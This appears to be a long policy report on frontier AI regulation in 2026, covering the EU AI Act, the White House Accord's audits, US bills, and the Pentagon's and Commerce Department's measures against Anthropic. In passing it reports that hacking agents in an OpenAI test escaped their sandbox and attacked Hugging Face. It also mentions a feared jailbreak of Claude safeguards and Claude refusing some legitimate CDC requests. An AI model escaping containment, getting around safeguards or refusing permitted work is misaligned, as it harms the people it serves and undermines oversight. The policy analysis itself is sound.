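These rules work best on companies with European customers. OpenAI and Google would lose a large market if they refused to comply. A Chinese laboratory that publishes weights online and has no offices or paying customers in Europe has much less to lose, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from it. A company can also avoid the Act by keeping its model out of Europe, but an escaped agent could still attack a European hospital.

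### Models used only inside the company

The Hugging Face breach made it urgent to know whether the Act covers internal models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases.

The argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models rests on two provisions. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) excludes such work from the Act's scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing things on the market. On this view, the AI Office cannot withdraw a model that its developer has not placed on the market.

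The argument that the Act covers unreleased models starts from Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. If a developer builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model generally counts as being on the market. Purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that relied on an unreleased frontier model for its own research might therefore have duties under the Act.

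Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. A model under evaluation may not be "in service", so the argument is stronger for a model that employees use every day.

The Commission has been somewhat inconsistent about when the duties apply. It told Soares that they apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless the model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Under that position, the Commission can punish an escape but will find it harder to require a better sandbox beforehand.

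OpenAI's other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, may be a simpler case. If OpenAI was already selling it in Europe in July, the Commission could argue that the company's duties to reduce the model's risks also covered internal tests. No court has ruled on either question.

### Open-weight models

Article 53(2) exempts developers of open models from preparing technical documentation for authorities and information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

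The exemption for open models does not apply to those with systemic risk. The provider of an open model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP has all the duties in Articles 53 and 55, as the provider of a closed model would. Providers of models below the compute threshold have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold. Designation allows the Act to cover models that become highly capable with less compute, but it would do little good once the weights were public.

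The rules for model providers mostly don't apply to people who alter an open model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the original training compute. For the 3×10^25 FLOP model, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the person who does it would normally have no duties under Article 55.

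### Cost, delay and capacity

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years because they found its rules unclear and overlapping. The Omnibus granted much of what they wanted for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models.

The burden on frontier developers depends heavily on their size. Suppose compliance takes 30 people a year and costs $12 million. That is 1.6% of the $750 million in chip rental estimated earlier for a training run of 9.6×10^25 FLOP. A run just above 10^25 FLOP would cost about $78 million at the same rate, so compliance would add 15%. The objection is therefore weak for OpenAI and more serious for a smaller company that has just crossed the threshold. Raising the threshold would help such companies, but it would also exempt some capable models from the safety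 rules.

Developers might also release models later in Europe, or not at all. Meta kept its AI assistant out of the EU until March 2025 because privacy regulators objected, not because of the AI Act. The Act imposes no waiting period for approval, though a company may need extra weeks to arrange outside testing. Virkkunen worries more about rushed releases. She said competition could push companies to release products they had not tested enough, according to cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

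Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but not enough political backing, money or technical expertise. An open letter summarised by Uuk says that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify their training compute and test results.

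In response, the Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, Mätzler reports. It is also building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These should make it less dependent on the companies' own accounts. But Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company facing a market restriction could say it had shut the model down and moved to another one. OpenAI had already stopped using the research model from the Hugging Face attack before the AI Office sent its first request. To prevent another incident, the office would have to change how companies test their models, which is where its authority is most uncertain.

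### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that it regulates AI through a product-safety approach, like the EU's law. Its safety duties for the most capable models begin at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Developers of models above Korea's threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

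The United Kingdom has no law specifically for frontier developers. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the few companies that build the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. General laws on data protection, consumer rights and computer misuse still apply. AISI tests many leading models before release, with their developers' consent, and has more experience of this than the AI Office. If a developer refused, AISI could not demand access to the model, fine the company or keep the model off the British market.

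## The White House Accord and its outside audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord in which each company promised to have an outside auditor check its safety controls. The companies choose their own auditors and do not have to publish the results. The accord gives the government no way to punish a company that breaks its promise or to stop a dangerous model. In December the companies accepted their first deadlines, which cover hiring the auditors but not finishing an audit.

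### The four layers

The accord's full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

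Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
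3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to make the same check.
4. Name an independent committee of the board to receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them.

The controls apply during training as well as after release, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. But AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* points out that several signatories were already doing much of this. OpenAI had a board committee for safety, and METR's evaluators were working inside Anthropic by mid-October.

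The accord should change more at Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but their board committees will also be the easiest to overrule. A director usually counts as independent if she has no job or significant business with the company, but Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX have enough votes to replace her.

Suppose an auditor finds that staff at one of the six companies leave a quarter of serious alerts unread for a day. The auditor tells the board committee, which tells managers to fix the problem before the next launch. If the managers launch anyway, the accord provides no next step. Mondaq notes that the accord sets no testing method or penalty and puts no federal agency in charge. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it has no legal weight.

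A company could still get into legal trouble by lying about the accord. If it falsely told customers that it had passed an audit, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive.

### The first deadlines

Officials and the six companies met on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. The roadmaps in the table come from *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The article appeared in a small technology outlet and credits Semafor.

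| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team and hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter |
| 31 December 2026 | Produced roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for its controls |
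| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

Companies may therefore hire auditors a month before settling the standards the auditors will apply. Faisal adds that there is no date for completing an audit or putting all the safeguards into practice.

The White House says the companies "will aim" to hold the committee meetings by the end of January, although LaCasse calls the deadlines binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Nobody has announced a consequence for missing a date.

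### What an auditor would check

The accord allows companies to hire an "auditor or evaluator", but the work it describes, checking whether controls operate as intended, is an audit. An auditor examines a company's rules and records and what its staff actually did, whereas an evaluator gives a model tasks, such as breaking into a test network, and measures how well it does.

Take OpenAI's rule that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause an agent's work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could test it in four steps:

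1. Read the rule and judge whether it would prevent harm if everyone followed it.
2. Draw a random sample of past alerts and compare the times in the logs with the 30-minute limit.
3. Stage a fake incident without warning the on-call team, and see whom they tell.
4. Report the failures and return later to see whether the company has fixed them.

The size of the sample matters. If staff mishandle a fraction *f* of alerts, the chance that a random sample of *n* alerts contains at least one failure is about

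1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If staff mishandle 5% of alerts, an auditor who samples 59 has a 95% chance of catching at least one mishandled alert. If they mishandle only one in 1,000, the same sample has about a 6% chance, and the auditor would need to examine roughly 3,000 alerts to reach 95%. Sampling can therefore reveal sloppy routines but will probably miss a single disastrous decision, such as OpenAI's decision in June to let its hacking test continue. To find a decision like that, an auditor has to review every one of the most serious alerts.

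The test that led to the Hugging Face breach was a model evaluation of how well agents could hack. It gave OpenAI no information about whether the sandbox would contain them. An auditor might have asked why so many agents shared one login to the package store, or whether senior managers knew about the agents' message board. An audit probably would not have found the new flaw that the agents used in July.

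The phrase "operating as intended" is a weakness in the accord because the company decides what it intends. A developer that plans to review one alert in ten, and does so, could pass the audit. The minimum standards due in January could prevent this if the companies make them demanding. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development.

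### How independent are the auditors?

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly false. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the same client and creating a board to inspect their work. Under the accord, no equivalent board inspects AI auditors.

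An experiment in Gujarat, India, also provides evidence that the arrangement matters. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and re-measured some of the pollution to check their work. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the result. A smokestack reading is also easier to check than a judgement about an AI company's controls. Still, a similar pool, funded by all six signatories, would be a clear improvement on letting each company pick its own auditor.

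Nobody accredits auditors for the accord. If the administration chose the accreditors, it could exclude its critics, and Trump's officials have distrusted the best-qualified evaluators. Eastland attributes this distrust partly to many evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Crowell & Moring reports that California has just passed laws to validate AI auditors, which might give companies a list of auditors that the White House does not control.

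The audit results go to the board committee. The accord does not require companies to publish them or send them to the government, so customers may have only a company's word that it passed. Publishing every detail would help attackers, but a company could safely publish a short statement of who did the audit, what it covered and how many serious problems remained.

The most prominent complaint about these gaps comes from Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of auditors' work. She gives the example of a firm auditing controls it helped design. She is right about the conflict of interest, but strict accreditation rules would also bring business to firms like hers and might exclude a non-profit such as METR. Desai concedes that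 technical evaluators and professional auditors each have skills the other lacks, which is a good argument for using both.

### Government testing before release

The accord followed a more specific federal scheme for testing models before release. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) links the order to alarm over the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

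Industry strongly influenced the length of the review. The draft allowed up to 90 days, but tech companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), relying on Semafor, reports that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May after calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies competing with China. OpenAI had supported the longer review.

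The scheme works roughly as follows, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*:

1. The National Security Agency, with other agencies, sets a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. A developer that volunteers finds out from the government whether its model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. If it does, the agencies examine the model before other trusted partners receive it, and they help choose those partners.
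4. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury helps companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, find and repair flaws.

The government gains time to repair systems but not a veto, because the order explicitly rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models. Even so, a month's delay can be expensive unless the developer hands over the model while still running its own tests.

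Agencies had 60 days to develop the benchmark. Three days after the deadline, the White House met the leading companies to clear up confusion about the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. There is good reason to classify the tests, since attackers could learn from them, but less reason to hide the procedure from companies that may have to use it.

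The main civilian testing body is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025.

In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws could have let an intruder take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI depends on such cooperation because it cannot compel a company to submit a model or withhold one.

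### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, who also leads the Federal Trade Commission, is one of its three vice chairs. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Sacks is taking part from outside the government.

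The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' second set of deadlines. Under its charter, the task force will also study whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their safeguards. This could lead to a national version of the reporting duties that some states have.

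But the task force starts out favoring self-policing. It will treat industry as the main manager of AI risks and recommend improvements "under existing authorities", according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, another member, has said that people at the labs "have to accept responsibility", according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Clayton says the risk of not being first is high. House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer doubt that a task force without backing from Congress can provide lasting protection.

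### Have companies kept earlier promises?

Five of the accord's six signatories made similar promises to President Biden. Seven companies signed in July 2023, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, followed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Their promises included outside testing, protection of unreleased weights and public reports on their models' limits. CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven* describes the original terms.

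*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero. The scores therefore measure only what outsiders could confirm. Good scores also don't show that the promise caused the behaviour, since a developer may test its models to please customers. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked the 16 companies whether they would keep their promises. Only a handful said publicly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

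The pledge companies made in Seoul in 2024 was easier to check, because they had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 had published a framework by December 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored those 12 in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would have scored only 52%.

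The criteria were stricter than the pledge, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. But one of the most common gaps was the lack of a clear level of danger at which development would stop, and setting such a level was close to the companies' central promise.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

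Companies seem to keep a promise more reliably when it has a deadline and outsiders can see the result. The six signatories will therefore probably meet most of the accord's first deadlines, since hiring an auditor and holding a meeting are easy, and failing to do either would be embarrassing. They are much less certain to fix what the auditors find.

#### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest and vaguest promises are ten principles for developing AI responsibly, which the Ditchley Foundation published on 4 December 2026 at a reception with King Charles III at Buckingham Palace. Work on them began in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories.

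One principle is that developers should rigorously test capabilities that could do serious or irreversible harm. Another is that people must remain responsible for decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone medical care or freedom. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) lists all ten and notes that the document is not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. The principles provide for no auditors or deadlines, so they are less demanding for developers than the accord.

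The principles could still influence negotiations between governments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to approve an agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

### The argument over binding rules

The best argument for a law is that developers do not bear all the harm their accidents cause. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told AP that the American public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions developers make as they race one another. A voluntary accord does little about this, but a law could make every competitor pay for audits.

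Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar point in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026). He welcomed the June order as a step in the right direction but said that voluntary frameworks "are not enough". He wants the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

Opponents of regulation have several serious arguments:

- Delay could help China. Sacks calls unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to American innovation.
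- Technical rules can become obsolete before they take effect.
- Officials could use a power over releases to punish a company they dislike. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute raised this danger even about the voluntary June scheme.
- Smaller developers may not be able to afford the audits.

Most of these objections apply more to a government veto than to compulsory audits. An auditor can work while a company trains and sells its models, so nobody has to wait. A law could require effective controls and independent checks without saying how to build the controls. According to Mondaq, this approach would go out of date more slowly than detailed technical rules. The law could also exempt small companies. The danger of political abuse is harder to remove, because a government that can stop a reckless developer could also stop a careful one that has annoyed the president. Requiring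 a judge's approval would reduce that danger.

### Bills in Congress

Anthropic has proposed roughly that in a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The bill builds on a framework for developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer, and the evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks to the department.

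Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

Baker Botts observes that no disclosed incident has yet caused so much harm. The department could still use the power, because the test concerns future risk. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, it could have argued that the same agents might next attack a hospital network. It would have had to persuade a judge that such an attack was likely enough and could be that destructive, probably using evidence held by OpenAI.

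The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an interest in that clause, since government directives have taken some of its models off the market. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stricter system in September 2025. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department would test advanced models, and a developer that released one without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day.

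| Measure | Who examines the developer or model | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor the company chooses | It could not |
| June 2026 order | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | It could not |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department asks a federal judge |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Release is illegal unless the developer takes part in testing |

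A fine of $1 million a day would total $365 million a year, which Anthropic earned in about two days in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on release would probably worry a large developer more than the fine. Anthropic's draft is easier on developers because the government has to prove a specific danger before it can interfere, so a model stays on sale if the evidence is unclear.

Other proposals are closer to the accord. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte have drafted the Great American AI Act. In June, OpenAI published its own plan, which Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones.

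Democrats will lead the new Congress that meets in January 2027, LaCasse reports, and companies have begun to lobby it. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wrote to Congress on 4 December asking for a separate AI regulator. Bills that have not passed by January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto any bill that passes, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. However, the accord he signed includes the concession that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

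## The Pentagon's and Commerce Department's measures against Anthropic

The Trump administration acted against Anthropic twice in 2026 without using any AI safety law. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk because it refused to remove a guardrail that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Claude models, apparently because it feared that a guardrail was too weak, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

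### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin noted in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

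In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to obtain Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

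On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors, suppliers and partners from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the ban, read literally, would have required them to stop selling Claude and renting computers to Anthropic.

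The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so losing it alone would not have hurt the company much. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, and it later had to explain this political risk in its prospectus.

### What the designation does

A supply-chain designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Congress created this power to stop enemies from sabotaging military systems through their suppliers. Anthropic was the first American company to publicly receive the designation, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

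The formal designation of 3 March was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It relied on two laws, which A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* compares. Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts because cases under the broader law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

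| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from | Contracts for national security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons | Pentagon contracts more broadly |
| Could it spread to civilian agencies? | No | Yes, after a review by several agencies |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
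| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Under the supply chain risk designation that survived, a contractor may not use Claude in software it builds for the Pentagon, but it can still use Claude for other work, such as an airline's booking system. Civilian agencies may also use Anthropic's products, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

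### Why the courts disagreed

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, and in August she ruled against the government on nearly every claim. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for publicly criticising them, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all business with the company.

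The case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, although the Pentagon's own rules required the risk assessment to come from its intelligence under secretary. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

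Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that a company arguing openly over contract terms does not fit that description. Section 4713 covers manipulation by any person, adversary or not, which helps explain why the D.C. Circuit could uphold the designation under that section while saying it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions. Judge Gregory Katsas said for the majority that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, he wrote, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design a model to refuse work the contract allowed.

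The wording of the laws does not fully explain why the courts disagreed, because the D.C. Circuit also rejected the free speech and due process claims that Lin had accepted on largely the same events. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which appears to reprint an ABC News report.

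Henderson's reading seems closer to what Congress was worried about. Every leading American developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reasoning the Pentagon might be able to designate any of them. But the majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, so a developer that accepts the Pentagon's terms is probably safe from designation. That gives the Pentagon considerable leverage in the next negotiation.

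On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government had also appealed Lin's provisional order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

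The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officers call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

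A commander needs to know that a tool will work when ordered. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's legitimate requests. Anthropic helped fix the problem, but a similar refusal in combat could get people killed before anyone fixed it. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, though tests can miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances.

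Anthropic argued that its limits reflected what its models could safely do. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and as Claude's developer it is well placed to judge that. Its argument about surveillance was partly political. Amodei said AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was "not written to address". He may be right, but that would mean Anthropic was asking for stricter rules than Congress had passed, so the government's complaint about a supplier making policy is stronger here.

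Neither argument justifies the punishment. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. There is also considerable evidence that the administration singled Anthropic out. Hegseth had threatened to ban Claude as a danger, but he had also threatened to commandeer it as a necessity. By April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Claude Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company, and so did 149 former judges.

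### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said at the time that the contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for domestic mass surveillance or to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. It also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters.

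Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. A limit that depends on existing law and Pentagon policy adds little protection beyond what they already provide, and the Pentagon can change its policy. But if OpenAI's filters work as described, they would give OpenAI more technical control over its models than Anthropic had over the copies of Claude on military systems.

xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in the same month. Google had dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, and Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in late 2024. Anthropic therefore kept its two limits, but it could not impose them on the military, which could turn to suppliers with looser terms.

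### Export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department notified Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were subject to the Export Administration Regulations (Dasgupta, 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*). These regulations are the main American rules on exporting technology with both civilian and military uses. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the move as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

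The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees because, under American export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country can count as an export. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

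The directive therefore caused the suspension of Fable 5, but it did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic could in theory have blocked only foreigners, but a company that buys Claude may have employees of many nationalities, and its software may send requests automatically on behalf of any of them. Deliberately breaking export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic had good reason not to guess users' nationalities.

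The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic began restoring general access the next day.

The only detailed explanation comes from Anthropic, which said officials were concerned about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding security flaws. Because Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, a reliable jailbreak could have given any Fable customer some of the abilities Anthropic reserved for a selected group. This would also explain why Mythos 5 came back first, since the government could check who was using it.

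Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, writes that the Commerce Department's export controls on the two models followed the Pentagon's designation and that the department never explained the controls. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that Commerce lifted the controls after reviewing national security concerns.

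That Commerce acted after the Pentagon does not show that it was continuing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests a wider concern about hacking. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified that difference without the evidence on the jailbreak. Sam Altman did not object to extensive testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

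### Fast powers with few conditions

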